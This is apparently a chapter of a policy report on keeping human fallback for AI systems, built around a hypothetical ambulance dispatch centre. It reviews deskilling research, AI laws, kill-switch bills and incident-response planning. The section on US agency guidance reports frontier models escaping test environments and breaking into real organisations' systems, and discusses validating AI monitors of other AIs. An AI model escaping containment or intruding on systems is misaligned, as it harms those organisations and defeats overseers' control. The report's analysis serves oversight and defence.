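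*Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026), a Norwegian trial, found no such loss. The researchers followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they had AI, while they used it and after they lost access to it. The experienced doctors found a polyp of at least 5 millimetres in 28.3% of patients before they had AI and 27.2% after they lost it. Among the less experienced doctors, the rate rose from 31.9% to 39.5% with AI and was 36.3% after they lost it, but the remaining gain was not significant after adjustment. The trial was too small to exclude a moderate loss, as the confidence interval for the experienced doctors allows a fall to roughly 23%.

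Both results could be right. The Norwegian doctors worked for months without AI after using it, while the Polish doctors switched back and forth. Pedersen and colleagues suggested that the effect might fade once the AI is gone. Even a temporary effect could weaken a fallback, though. When the shift lead turns off the ranking on Saturday evening, the staff will have been relying on it until that minute, which is much closer to the Polish doctors' situation.

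There is even less evidence on people who learn with AI from the start. Orzeszko, Gach and colleagues (2025) reported in *The implementation of computer-aided detection in an initial endoscopy training* that trainees who had learned with AI had better results later on. They studied only six endoscopists, so one gifted trainee could have shifted the result.

### Green's objection to oversight rules

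In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green examined 41 policies that call for human oversight and argued that people mostly cannot do what these policies ask. For example, Article 14 of the EU AI Act expects overseers to stay aware of automation bias, which is hard to do. Requiring oversight that people cannot provide gives false reassurance, and an agency can use the requirement to justify a system that would be too flawed to run alone. Green proposed that before using an algorithm, an agency should have to show evidence that the algorithm is appropriate and that the planned oversight works, and then submit its case to public review.

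Sánchez describes a trial with 44 doctors who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Those who received wrong advice from a language model still reasoned less accurately than those who received its normal advice. This shows that completing a course is weak evidence that someone will catch an error. Because the trial included no untrained doctors, it cannot show whether they would have done even worse.

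Practice with feedback looks more promising. Drivers were faster on their second takeover. In the coding experiment, participants saw their results after three tasks, and the silent defects they caught rose from 10 of 36 to 18 of 35. They had also had more time to get used to the software by then, so feedback may explain only part of the improvement.

Another option is to have people check less, but how much they need to check depends heavily on the system. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a comparison of two AI systems whose accuracy without human help differed by only 0.3 percentage points. To reach the same 76% reliability, people had to review 29.6% of one system's work and 39.2% of the other's. If a centre took 60 calls an hour and each review took four minutes, it would need 71 minutes of staff time every hour for the first system and 94 for the second. The centre could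 not predict this 23-minute difference from the accuracy figures alone.

Green's objection is therefore strong where a rule relies on people to notice silent errors. It is weaker where the takeover begins with an unmistakable signal, such as a frozen screen or a shift lead's order to switch to manual, because staff can rehearse that kind of takeover and a regulator can watch them do it. But the ambulance centre needs staff both to notice errors and to take over, because somebody has to spot the bad rankings before anyone gives the order to switch.

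### Elish's moral crumple zone

Madeleine Elish, an anthropologist, argued in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019) that when an automated system fails, the person nearest to it can end up absorbing the blame, even if they had little real control. This protects the technology and its makers, much as a car's crumple zone protects the people inside by taking the force of a crash. Air France 447 was one of her cases. Accounts of the accident can easily focus on a pilot who pulled back on the stick when he should have pushed it forward, and leave out the training, the probes and an alarm that returned when he did the right thing.

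Sánchez cites a September 2026 opinion article reporting that patients in England have begun to bring negligence claims against the health service over care in which AI may have played a part. A doctor could be liable for a misdiagnosis after following a wrong AI recommendation, or for ignoring a correct one. Allan Tucker, another of the experts who commented on the Polish study, thought that doctors might find it safer to agree with the AI than to defend overruling it. If so, fear of blame would add to automation bias.

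Interface design can make matters worse. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes "approval fatigue", in which an agent asks for permission so often that users stop reading the requests. Each click still leaves a record that a person agreed. Mitchell and colleagues want employers to rotate overseers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills, but this is a position paper and does not test whether these measures work.

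Drills and workload limits partly answer Elish because they produce evidence about the organisation as well as the individual. If half the staff fail the same drill, it is hard to argue that the call-taker on duty was unusually careless. If the roster gave one person 30 four-minute calls an hour, the centre had planned two hours of work for every hour. A shift lead who did nothing despite clear evidence, a working fallback and plenty of time would still bear some responsibility. But an investigator can tell these cases apart only if the centre recorded its drills and staffing before the accident.

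### What would a duty have to measure?

A regulator would need to watch staff use the manual procedure to find out whether they can take over. If a rule required only "trained staff" and a "manual procedure", a centre could comply by showing training certificates and written instructions.

The most direct measure is an unannounced drill. Someone switches off the ranking, or a copy of it fed with recorded calls, and the centre records how long staff take to produce their first correct ranking and how many urgent patients they rank too low. The centre should report the slowest times as well as the average. A few successful drills are weak evidence, because even after 20 successes in a row, the true failure rate could still be as high as 14% (at the 95% confidence level).

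Some drills should start without a signal and hide wrong rankings among correct ones, to test whether staff notice. These drills should run in the simulator, because Bainbridge warned that operators would stop trusting a live system if it were made to fail more often to keep them alert. Asking staff how confident they feel can't replace the drills, since the programmers were confident even when they missed defects.

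Unaided practice is easier to count. If the centre's staff rank one call in ten by hand, they rank 144 a day, which gives them almost ten hours of practice in total. Split equally among 40 people, that is about seven hours each per month. The regulator should ask for each person's hours, because the day shift might be doing nearly all of the ranking by hand. No study reviewed here establishes how many hours are enough, so the centre would have to compare the hours with the drill results.

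The same calls can show whether skills are fading. The centre would collect more than 4,000 hand-ranked calls a month, about twice the number of examinations in the whole Polish study. If someone checked each ranking against what the ambulance crew found, a change of two percentage points in the error rate would probably be distinguishable from chance. Checking against the software's ranking would not work, because staff who had learned to make the same mistakes as the software would score well. Sánchez proposes similar audits of unaided competence and tracking how often people override the AI, but notes that nobody has yet validated either as a safety measure. A low override rate could mean either that the software is excellent or that staff have stopped checking its rankings.

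The duty would also need a consequence for failing. Bainbridge held that when a process goes wrong too fast for any person to respond, the response must be automatic, and that nobody should build the process if an automatic response is impossible and the consequences of failure are unacceptable. A regulator could apply the same reasoning to the ambulance centre. If the Saturday night shift cannot rank calls safely by hand, the centre can add staff or practice, but it should not use the software to order the queue on Saturday nights until the shift passes the drill.

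## What do AI laws and government rules say about human fallback?

None of the main AI laws would require the ambulance centre's Saturday night shift to pass a drill. A 2025 Montana bill came closest. It would have required operators of critical infrastructure to test a plan for running without AI, but legislators removed that requirement before passing the bill. Other rules call for an override, a backup, an appeal or an off switch, but a centre could have all of these and still be unable to rank calls by hand. How much a rule protects callers depends on whether it requires someone to have a working fallback, test it and prove to an outsider that it works, and most rules require only the first of these.

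### The Blueprint's fallback

The White House's 2022 Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights asked for more evidence than most that human fallback works. It said people should have access to "a fallback and escalation process" if an automated system failed, made an error or produced a decision they wanted to contest. Organisations should test whether people who struggle with the automated system can find and use the human route, since they may be the most likely to need it. Organisations should also regularly publish how many people asked for help and their average and longest waits.

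The Blueprint also said that after a person overrules the software, the organisation should enter the new decision everywhere the old one went, undo the consequences of the old one and try to prevent the same error from recurring. By that standard, the call-taker who moved the man with the heart attack up the queue had completed only the first step.

The Blueprint's provisions were not binding. In March 2024 the Biden administration's budget office made a version of them binding on federal agencies through memorandum M-24-10. The Trump administration replaced that memorandum a year later, and the Blueprint is now on an archive site under a "historical material" notice.

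Some narrower fallback laws never depended on the Blueprint. The Blueprint reported that at least 24 states had ballot-curing laws, which let voters correct their ballots when, for example, signature-matching software wrongly flags them. An official can tell the voter about the problem, and the voter usually has time to fix it.

### What Montana removed

The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mostly restrains government, requiring any restriction on privately owning or using computing resources to be narrowly tailored to a compelling government interest. As introduced, the bill also required anyone who let an AI system control critical infrastructure, even in part, to be able to disable the AI's control and return to human control "within a reasonable amount of time". The deployer needed a policy with a fallback mechanism and a redundancy plan, so that it could keep the facility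 running without the AI. It had to test this policy and review it every year.

The draft therefore required both a way to turn the AI off and a fallback to replace it, and PauseAI UK later asked the British Parliament for the same combination. But it left open how quickly deployers had to return to manual control. A waterworks with eight hours of supply in its tower could reasonably take an hour, while a grid operator balancing supply and demand might have less than a minute. The bill required a yearly review of the policy but did not specify how often deployers had to test it, so a single test might have been enough. It also did not name an inspector, require deployers to show anyone the results, or set a penalty.

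The version that the Montana Legislature enacted requires only a risk management policy. The policy must be "reasonable" and consider a recognised framework, such as NIST's. The deployer must develop it "after deploying the system", but the law sets no deadline. Read literally, a water company could put an AI system in control of its pumps and write the policy months later. The same text, including a reference to an "ISO/IEC 4200" standard that is presumably an error for ISO/IEC 42001, now appears in the Montana Code Annotated as *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025).

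NIST's framework covers ways to deactivate a system that isn't working as intended and contingency processes for when a supplier's AI fails. But a company can consider the framework without following it. For example, it could read the passage on contingencies, decide that keeping manual operators is too expensive, write down its reasons and argue that the resulting policy is reasonable.

The enacted law also covers fewer systems. According to MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* (2025), state law lists 22 categories of critical infrastructure, including power plants, water systems and telecommunications networks. The act now covers AI at such a facility only if the AI makes, or is a substantial factor in making, a "consequential decision", which the act does not define. The act exempts software that does preparatory work for such a decision. It also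 exempts natural-language systems that make recommendations, provided they have an acceptable use policy against unlawful content. An AI system that advises a control-room operator in plain English might therefore be exempt, even if the operator always does what it recommends.

Legislators also changed the definitions' examples of a compelling government interest, which could affect future rules. One example in the first draft was ensuring that people can shut down AI-controlled infrastructure and return it to human control. The enacted law replaced it with the development of a risk management policy. Both lists are open-ended, so a Montana agency could still defend a future fallback rule in court, but it would have to argue that human fallback is a compelling government interest, which the first draft had stated explicitly.

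MultiState, which tracks state legislation, reported the removal without giving the legislators' reasons. The bill's sponsor, Senator Daniel Zolnikov, argued only against AI regulation in general. He told Pluribus News that most states were going in the wrong direction "because of fear-mongering" and that this was unfair to business.

The last sentence of the enacted section on critical infrastructure accepts "a plan prepared under federal requirements" as compliance, which suggests a more specific argument. Some facilities already face federal rules that are stricter than Montana's draft. NERC, which sets mandatory reliability standards for the North American grid, has a standard for the loss of a control centre, EOP-008, that requires grid operators to have a plan for getting backup functions fully running within two hours. Each year they must run a test that shows how long the transition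 takes and keeps the backup going for at least two hours, and document the results. A second, vaguer state duty would have added little for these operators.

Even so, the argument does not apply to every case. A backup control room that runs the same AI software would reproduce a blind spot like the one in the ambulance centre's update. Larger water utilities must also prepare federal emergency response plans, but these deal with natural hazards and deliberate attacks and need not mention AI. Such a plan might still satisfy the Montana clause, which does not explicitly require the federal plan to cover the AI system.

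No other state seems to have used the stronger wording at the time. In April 2025, MultiState knew of only one other explicit "right to compute" proposal, a constitutional amendment in New Hampshire, and mentioned no state that had taken up the text Montana dropped.

### Does the EU AI Act require a service to continue without AI?

Three articles of the EU AI Act are relevant to human fallback, but none is binding yet because legislators postponed the duties for high-risk systems.

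**Article 14** requires the provider to design the system so that people can oversee it effectively. As far as is appropriate and proportionate, the overseer must be able to disregard or reverse an output, decide not to use the system, and halt it "in a safe state" with a stop button or a similar procedure. The ambulance centre's provider would therefore have to design the system so that the call-taker can change a class and the shift lead can switch the ranking off.

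**Article 15** requires the system to be as resilient as possible to errors and faults. Providers may achieve this through technical redundancy, "which may include backup or fail-safe plans". The word "may" leaves the choice to the provider, and the article covers the AI system rather than the service that depends on it. A second server running the same model would count as redundancy and would help if the first crashed, but it would put the man with the heart attack in the same place in the queue.

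**Article 26** requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. If the deployer has reason to think that using the system as instructed presents a risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, it must suspend use. The shift lead who has found two similar calls on the Saturday night may therefore be legally required to turn the ranking off. The article does not cover how the centre should then rank the next caller. One well-trained supervisor might satisfy the competence requirement, but ranking 60 calls an hour by hand takes at least five people.

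Together, the three articles do not expressly require the service to continue. A lawyer for a patient's family could still try to find such a duty in them, perhaps starting with the words "safe state". The argument would be that stopping the software while forty callers wait in no particular order is hardly safe, so the provider should at least have designed the system to leave a usable list. That is a fair reading, but it covers only the moment of stopping and does not require anyone to be on shift for the hours afterwards.

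A provider's instructions for use can also make a human fallback mandatory. Under Article 14, the provider can identify oversight measures for the deployer to carry out. If the instructions include a staffed manual procedure, Article 26 obliges the centre to follow them. How strong the fallback is then depends on the provider, which may be selling the software partly on the promise that a centre will need fewer people. The provider has little reason to write a demanding instruction unless a regulator or customer insists.

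Article 27 adds a duty for public bodies and private organisations that provide public services. Before first using most kinds of high-risk system, they must assess its effects on fundamental rights, describe what they will do if the risks materialise, and notify the regulator of the results. A publicly run ambulance centre might satisfy the second requirement by writing "staff will rank calls manually", and the article does not require a drill to test that plan. It also exempts AI used as a safety component in critical infrastructure, so a power company would not have to describe a plan for such a system.

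Some operators have a continuity duty under other EU law. The NIS2 directive on cybersecurity requires organisations in sectors such as energy and health to have business continuity measures, including backups, disaster recovery and crisis management. An operator under NIS2 would struggle to justify an AI outage that stopped its whole service. The directive is about the security of networks and information systems, though, so it is poorly suited to a model that keeps running but gives heart attacks too low a priority.

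### Rules for governments' own AI

Governments can also set rules for their own departments without passing a new law. The Biden administration's memo M-24-10 borrowed the Blueprint's language. It required federal agencies, where practicable, to offer timely human consideration through "a fallback and escalation system" to people who wanted to contest an AI system's effects on them. Agencies also had to let people opt out in favour of a human alternative, with exceptions.

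The Trump administration's replacement, M-25-21, dropped the opt-out in April 2025. Its main safeguards apply to "high-impact" AI, whose output is a principal basis for decisions or actions with a significant effect on rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system before deployment, monitor it afterwards, train the people who operate it and offer affected people a timely human review and an appeal where appropriate. When practicable, they must also ensure that the system has a suitable fail-safe to minimise the risk of significant harm. The fail-safe could be a way to continue the work by hand or a way to stop safely.

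Under the memorandum, an agency that does not meet the minimum practices must safely stop using the AI unless its chief AI officer grants a waiver. One ground for a waiver is that compliance would create an unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations. An agency that had let its manual process lapse could find it easier to make that argument, because switching off the AI would halt the work. A reviewer would do well to ask why the agency can no longer manage without the AI before accepting the waiver.

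Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making, which took effect in 2019, dealt more directly with keeping services running during an outage. Departments fill in a questionnaire that sorts each system into one of four impact levels, and publish the results. At the top two levels, where the effects are hard or impossible to reverse, a person has to make the final decision. The 2019 text also required contingency plans or backup systems at these levels in case the automated system was unavailable. The Treasury Board, the cabinet committee that oversees federal administration, has since revised the directive several times but kept the four levels.

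The 2019 wording would cover software that freezes. It is less clear that it would cover software that keeps running but gives wrong results, since a contingency plan is needed only once someone decides to switch the software off. The rule on final decisions helps a little, because it keeps a person involved in every case. But research on automation bias and fading skills suggests that approving a machine's recommendations all year is poor preparation for working without them.

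Neither the American memorandum nor the Canadian directive would apply to most ambulance centres, because they bind federal bodies, while cities, states and provinces generally run emergency dispatch. The Seattle Fire Department, for example, can use its call software without following M-25-21.

### Emergency shutdown powers

In November 2026, politicians in California and Congress proposed powers to stop dangerous AI models. These proposals concern the provider's ability to turn a model off. They are easy to confuse with human fallback because both involve shutting something down.

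In September, California Governor Gavin Newsom ordered a study that asked experts to consider a shutoff but did not require one, according to CBS News' *Newsom order forms California AI panel to study "kill switch" creation* (2026). The resulting recommendations, published on 18 November in the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), would require AI companies to develop "verified risk-containment protocols" to shut down their models if needed. They would also let the state order an immediate shutdown in an emergency. The word "verified" suggests that companies would have to prove these protocols work, which is more than Montana's first draft required of deployers.

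Newsom's AI safety recommendations are not law, but Governor-elect Xavier Becerra has promised to move quickly on legislation in January, according to Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026). KTVU's *California senators introduce 'landmark' AI bills* (2026) reported that state lawmakers introduced a package of bills on 7 December that includes emergency shutdown plans for unsafe AI and stronger human oversight.

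Three US representatives published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on 19 November (Office of Congresswoman Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). The bill would include emergency authority to stop models that pose a "serious and immediate danger", according to *Emergency AI Powers Need Clear, Testable Triggers*, a Bureau of AI article for risk managers. Neither this phrase nor California's "emergency" specifies what evidence would be enough to meet it, according to the same article.

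An earlier federal bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, is more concrete. It would require developers of the most powerful systems to keep the technical ability to slow, suspend or shut them down (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *Reps Lieu and Moran Introduce Bill to Require Kill Switch*, 2026). It would generally cover systems developed with more than $100 million worth of computing power, at companies that earn at least $500 million a year from them. The Department of Homeland Security could order an emergency shutdown after a loss of control, or after unintended conduct that caused at least ten deaths or $100 million in damage (TechRepublic, *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI*, 2026). Ignoring the order could cost a company up to $20 million a day (Office of Congressman Ted Lieu, *House lawmakers introduce bipartisan AI kill switch bill*).

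The fault at the ambulance centre would fall well below these thresholds. One patient might die before anyone noticed the fault, and a company that makes call-ranking software is unlikely to have spent $100 million on computing power. The centre would need its own way to switch off the ranking, whatever happened to the bill.

The centre could still lose its software to a shutdown order. If the provider built the ranking on another company's large model, and the government ordered that model offline after an unrelated cyberattack, the ranking would stop at every centre that used the model, even though the ranking itself had no fault. Neighbouring centres often help each other in an emergency, but here they would all be short of staff at the same time. An order to slow the model down could also cause problems, because the rankings might arrive too late to be of use.

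The Commerce Department has already used an export law to shut down two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, according to Lieu's office. Bureau of AI advised organisations that rely on another company's model to ask what would happen to their operations if the authorities shut it down. It recommended recording how each high-impact system can be disabled, who can do it, how long it takes and what else breaks, then running a live drill where feasible. Neither California's three headline recommendations nor the Kill Switch Act's main provisions, as listed by Lieu's office, would require organisations that depend on a model to make these preparations.

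Frazier (2026), in *Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?*, objected that kill-switch proposals leave it dangerously unclear who would give the order, what it would shut off and when it would be justified. Better drafting could settle much of that, but an official with clear authority and good evidence might still leave a dangerous model running if they knew that hundreds of dispatch centres and hospitals had nothing to switch to. That official would face the shift lead's dilemma on a much larger scale. A legislature that wants a usable shutdown power should therefore also require essential services to show, in a drill, that they can work without the model.

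## What belongs in an incident-response plan for an AI system?

An incident-response plan specifies who may switch to the fallback and what evidence they need. It also covers slower work, such as finding the people the fault has already harmed and deciding when the system can go back into use.

### The ordinary cycle

Security teams have long written incident-response plans for computer break-ins. Many follow SP 800-61, a guide NIST first published in 2004. Alabama OIT's *Procedure 604P2 Incident Handling* (2022), written for the state's executive agencies, lists the four phases in the guide's 2012 edition: preparation; detection and analysis; containment, eradication and recovery; and post-incident activity.

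A team dealing with a virus on an office network, for example, has prepared by keeping backups and a list of people to call. When someone notices odd traffic, the team works out which machines are infected, disconnects them (containment), deletes the virus (eradication) and restores the lost files (recovery). Afterwards the team meets to discuss how the virus got in. The phases often repeat, because people cleaning one machine may find traces of the virus on another.

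Containment comes before eradication because a team can usually stop the damage faster than it can explain it. *800-61 and potential updates for AI cybersecurity incidents* (Nelson, 2026) reports that NIST kept the basic approach when it revised its incident-response guide in 2025, but now treats incident response as part of an organisation's whole cybersecurity strategy.

### Knight Capital

On the morning of 1 August 2012, the American stockbroker Knight Capital had a faulty system and no procedure for stopping it, and it lost more than $460 million. The Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates US stock markets, described what happened in an October 2013 order against the firm.

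Knight's program for sending customers' orders to the stock exchanges ran on eight servers. In the days before the failure, a technician had installed new code on seven of them and missed the eighth. Nobody checked the work, and no written procedure required a check. The new code reused a setting that had once activated a function Knight had abandoned in 2003 but never deleted. On the eighth server, the setting started the old function again. That function no longer detected when it had filled an order, so it kept trading.

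In about 45 minutes, the system turned 212 customer orders into more than 4 million trades in 154 stocks. Knight ended up with about $3.5 billion of shares it had not meant to buy and had sold about $3.15 billion of shares it did not own. Its eventual loss averaged roughly $10 million for every minute the fault ran.

Before the market opened, an internal system sent staff 97 emails with an error message that named the old function. Knight had not designed these emails as alerts, and staff generally did not read them when they arrived. Once trading began, the technology team looked for the cause while the system was still sending orders. In one attempted repair, the team removed the new code from the seven servers that were working correctly, and those servers then started running the old function too. The regulator found that Knight had no supervisory procedures to guide its staff in an incident.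 Knight paid a $12 million penalty without admitting or denying the findings.

The firm needed to contain the losses first, but the technicians were trying to eradicate the fault. A simple rule might have helped, such as disconnecting from the exchanges once the firm's unexplained holdings passed a set limit. If the losses built up evenly, stopping after five minutes would have kept them to about $51 million. The staff might not have followed such a rule, but without one they had to work out a response while the losses grew.

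Knight could also have stopped with fairly little disruption, because its customers could have sent their orders to another broker. An ambulance centre can't stop, so it has to include the move to manual ranking in the same procedure.

### What AI changes

Knight ran its own conventional software, its engineers could read the code, and mistakes showed up in the accounts as unwanted shares. A firm using an AI system may have none of these advantages. According to a talk abstract that NIST (2026) published for a workshop in May, the four phases need rethinking when an attacker targets a model or an autonomous agent. They need at least as much rethinking when the model fails without an attacker.

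Detection is harder because, as with the ambulance centre's update, a wrong output can look like a right one. A manager could count how often call-takers move patients up, but a rare fault would hardly affect the count. Suppose the centre takes 60 calls an hour and call-takers normally move up 2% of them, or about 29 a day. That number would vary by about five from day to day by chance, so three extra corrections would not stand out. The count could show a general decline in the software, but the plan also needs a trigger that a single alarming call can set off.

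Saul (2026), who runs the incident-response team for customers of Amazon Web Services, advises organisations to document, before anything goes wrong, how each AI system degrades and what gradual drift looks like. Saul says the teams that respond well did their governance work before it was urgent.

Harm can also be spread over many past decisions. Turning the ranking off protects only later callers. If the provider installed the update at noon on Friday, the software will have ranked about 1,980 calls by nine on Saturday evening. If nobody had noticed the fault for a year, the software would have ranked more than 500,000. Some of the affected patients might still be at home, and the centre can help them only if it works out who they are.

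The centre also has to keep the software's original output, because the error may be hard to reproduce. Many AI models choose their outputs partly at random, so an engineer who replays the man's call could see the software rank it correctly and conclude that the call-taker was mistaken. If the software gets that call wrong in 30% of runs, one replay will miss the fault 70% of the time, and ten replays will miss it about 3% of the time. If it gets the call wrong in 1% of runs, the engineer needs about 300 replays for a 95% chance of seeing the error.

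Finally, another company may control the model. The centre cannot inspect or repair the software, and the provider may be renting the underlying model from someone else. If that company changes the model, the ranking could change even though neither the centre nor the provider has installed anything. Coalition for Secure AI (2026), an industry framework for AI incident response, has a separate part on the responsibilities of providers and consumers. The centre needs a contract that gives it notice of changes, access to its own logs, the right to stay on an older version and phone support outside office hours.

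All of this slows the search for a cause. The search can take weeks, according to *AI Incident Response Guidebook* (Brennen, 2026), a slide deck from In-Q-Tel, a non-profit investor that works with US intelligence agencies. Brennen therefore recommends that, before deployment, every AI system have a short-term containment plan describing what to do with the system during those weeks.

### The ten US practices

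In the summer of 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta disclosed that their models had escaped from test environments and broken into real organisations' systems (Johnson, 2026, *Federal agencies recommend cyber controls, independent testing for frontier AI systems*). NIST, NSA and CISA responded in October with the most detailed official advice on AI incidents, which sets out ten voluntary practices in five stages. The agencies call the systems "super intelligence", which Johnson describes as the US government's preferred term.

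**Prepare.** Practice 1 is to build technical controls. An agent should have access only to the tools and data it needs, and its network connections should be limited to an approved list where possible. Developers should have a quick way to block or terminate it, and they should expect it to find and exploit mistakes in their security. Practice 2 is to prepare the organisation, which includes defining in advance what counts as an incident or near miss and how to score its severity, running drills, and opening a channel through which outsiders can report problems. The ambulance centre could use all of Practice 2. For example, a hospital doctor who receives a heart-attack patient two hours late should have a number to ring to report the delay.

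**Detect.** Practice 3 is to monitor for unexpected activity. Practice 4 is to validate and secure the monitors, which matters because developers often use one AI system to watch another. Chris Painter, the president of METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, told Congress in October that leading companies relied almost entirely on AI for monitoring in test environments because there was too much data for people to read. Johnson reports that the agencies cautioned against relying on AI alone. If an ambulance centre checked the ranking with a second model that had learned from similar calls, both models might miss the same phrase. The centre could test the monitor by mixing in recorded calls whose classes are known to be wrong.

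Under Respond, practice 5 is to collect, retain and analyse evidence, and practice 6 is to mitigate and shut down the undesired activity. This order makes some sense for an AI agent, because stopping it carelessly could erase the record of what it was doing. But at the centre, switching off the agent should never be delayed to collect evidence, so the logs have to be set up to survive a shutdown.

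One of Brennen's nine topics for a response policy is whether to watch the system (surveillance) or stop it (interdiction). A security team may learn something by watching an intruder for a while, but the ambulance centre can learn as much by running the faulty software on copies of calls, where the results don't affect anyone's place in the queue.

**Recover.** Practice 7 is to verify and strengthen containment before the agent resumes work. According to Johnson, the agencies also want executives who know the risks to be more closely involved in decisions to pause or restart a project. That suits a developer deciding whether to resume a test. It also suits a restart at the centre, but not a pause, because callers cannot wait while someone finds a director.

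Practice 8 is to coordinate with affected parties, practice 9 is to notify the government, and practice 10 is to share information publicly. The other centres running the update need a warning that night. A regulator needs a formal report, and the law may set a deadline for it. A public account can wait until the centre knows what happened.

The agencies wrote the practices mainly for training and evaluation, but added that these "may also apply to deployers". In its press release, NSA (2026) strongly encouraged every organisation using such technology to adopt them. The centre's software sorts calls and has no tools for taking actions, so it is not really an agent in the agencies' sense. Single-use infrastructure and limits on communication between agents would do little for it. The practices on drills, outside reports, evidence and restarting fit it much better because they depend less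 on what kind of AI has failed.

The agencies also recommend outside auditors, who could be useful to both groups, though people disagree about who should do the auditing. Johnson reports that critics complain OpenAI and Anthropic depend too heavily on a few small research organisations, such as METR and Redwood Research, when established incident-response firms are available. Those firms would know how to preserve logs and run a drill, but they might know less about why a model behaves as it does.

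### The ambulance centre's plan

Applied to the Saturday night, the centre's plan might run as follows.

| Time | Step | Who acts |
|---|---|---|
| 21:00 | The man calls, and the software puts him in a low class. | |
| 21:02 | **Trigger:** the call-taker moves him up, marks the class as dangerous and alerts the shift lead. Colleagues open the manual screen and take out the question cards. | Call-taker |
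| 21:02–21:08 | The lead searches for similar calls since the last update and finds two. | Shift lead |
| 21:09 | **Switch-off:** the lead turns off the ranking and calls in extra staff. | Shift lead, or a named deputy |
| From 21:09 | **Manual ranking:** staff rank new calls by hand and re-rank everyone still waiting, starting with the lowest class. | Trained call-takers |
| 21:15 | The centre rings the provider's emergency line with the version number and the phrase, and asks it to warn other centres. | Deputy |
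| 21:20 | **Logs:** a technician stops automatic deletion and copies the audio, transcripts, classes, corrections and software version. | On-call technician |
| By midnight | **Urgent review:** staff look for low-ranked patients whom no crew has seen, and call them back. | Clinician on duty |
| From Sunday | **Full review:** a clinical team checks the remaining calls since Friday and prepares the report to the regulator. | Medical director |
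| Before restart | Managers check the restart conditions. | Medical and operations directors |

In the earlier example, staff began ranking by hand 14 minutes after the call started, because they waited nine minutes for the lead's decision and then spent five minutes setting up. Under this plan, they set up while the lead investigates, so they can start after nine minutes. If the lead finds nothing, staff have lost a few minutes but practised setting up.

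The switch-off rule has to work for a tired person with incomplete evidence. One dangerous class that nobody can explain starts the search, and a second similar call requires the lead to turn the ranking off. The ranking is also turned off if the lead cannot rule out a wider fault after ten minutes. This rule will cause false alarms, and each one will require some hours of extra staffing and perhaps slow the detection of cardiac arrests. The centre could loosen the rule if false alarms became common. It should be slower to tighten the rule after a quiet year, because call-takers might only have stopped raising alarms.

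An organisation can also contain a fault without turning everything off. Saul recommends drawing up a decision tree covering what the organisation can isolate without halting its service and the consequences of doing nothing. The centre might ignore the software's class for any caller who mentions the chest, arm or jaw and rank only those calls by hand. That would take far fewer staff, but it relies on the lead having correctly guessed the extent of the fault from three calls, so it is a better option for Sunday than for the first ten minutes.

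The plan should also set the order in which staff review earlier calls. Suppose half of the 1,980 calls since Friday noon went into the two lower classes. At four minutes each, checking those 990 calls would take 66 staff hours, so the centre cannot finish before midnight. Searching the transcripts for the regional phrase takes minutes and could find the patients at greatest risk, but the same software produced the transcripts and may have transcribed the phrase wrongly. Staff should therefore also listen to recordings, starting with callers whom no ambulance has reached.

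The centre will want the software back quickly, because ranking 60 calls an hour by hand takes six people instead of two. That adds 96 hours of work a day if the load stays the same overnight, which the centre cannot easily sustain for the weeks that a full explanation may take. The obvious interim solution is to return to the version from before Friday. This follows the advice of the US and allied cyber agencies, which put reversibility and containment ahead of efficiency, according to Crowell & Moring's *American and Allied Cyber Agencies Issue First Joint Guidance*. But Knight's technicians also returned to an older version and made things worse. The centre and the provider should rehearse the return before they need it, and test the old version on the problem calls before using it to rank live ones.

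Whichever version comes back, the conditions for restarting could be these:

- The provider has explained the fault, or the centre has gone back to a version that does not have it.
- The software ranks the three known calls correctly over many replays, along with several hundred new recordings that use the phrase. With no dangerous errors in 300 varied recordings, the centre could be about 95% confident that the error rate on such calls was below 1%.
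- It also ranks a standard set of ordinary calls as well as before, in case the repair has broken something else.
- It runs silently beside the manual ranking for at least a day, and clinicians examine the disagreements.
- The medical and operations directors both approve the restart in writing, and call-takers know what went wrong.

The silent day provides weak evidence about this fault, because if one caller in 500 uses the phrase, only about three will do so in 1,440 calls. It is mainly useful for revealing problems that nobody thought to test for. The recordings may be less realistic, since actors may have to make most of them and may not sound like frightened people on bad lines.

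### How prepared are organisations?

Few organisations seem to have rehearsed anything like this. In a 2026 survey by ISACA, a professional association for people who work in IT security, audit and governance, 71% of organisations had run no AI incident-response exercise and 30% had not begun to address their response at all (Mascellino, 2026, *AI Incident Response Readiness Lags Behind AI Adoption, ISACA Finds*). Only 3% had mature, formal runbooks, which are step-by-step instructions for particular kinds of incident.

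Mascellino describes the respondents as European IT and cybersecurity professionals when reporting their answers on cyberattacks, but does not say how many took part or how many worked in emergency services, hospitals or utilities. Respondents may also not know what other departments do. For example, an ambulance service's operations manager could run a monthly manual-ranking drill without the security team hearing of it or thinking of it as an AI exercise. But an organisation with no security staff is unlikely to appear in such a survey, and it may be even less prepared.

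The survey's larger limitation is the range of incidents it considered. The exercises would cover sensitive data exposed through AI, AI-assisted phishing and fraud, and employees' misuse of generative AI. A company could rehearse all of these and still have no plan for a model that gives plausible wrong answers. Yet Brennen reports that 95% of 169 AI incidents from 1988 to 2021 involved no attacker. Those incidents predate today's AI agents and come from public media reports, which probably miss many attacks that companies kept quiet. Even if the true share is much lower, a plan limited to attacks would leave out a large proportion of incidents.

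An exercise can be short. In-Q-Tel runs 60-minute role-playing sessions. In one, a data scientist discovers bias in a deepfake-detection tool while governments are waiting to hear whether a video is real. An ambulance centre could spend an hour role-playing the Saturday night call. The session would show whether the shift lead believes they are allowed to turn the ranking off, but only a live drill would show whether the staff can then rank calls themselves.

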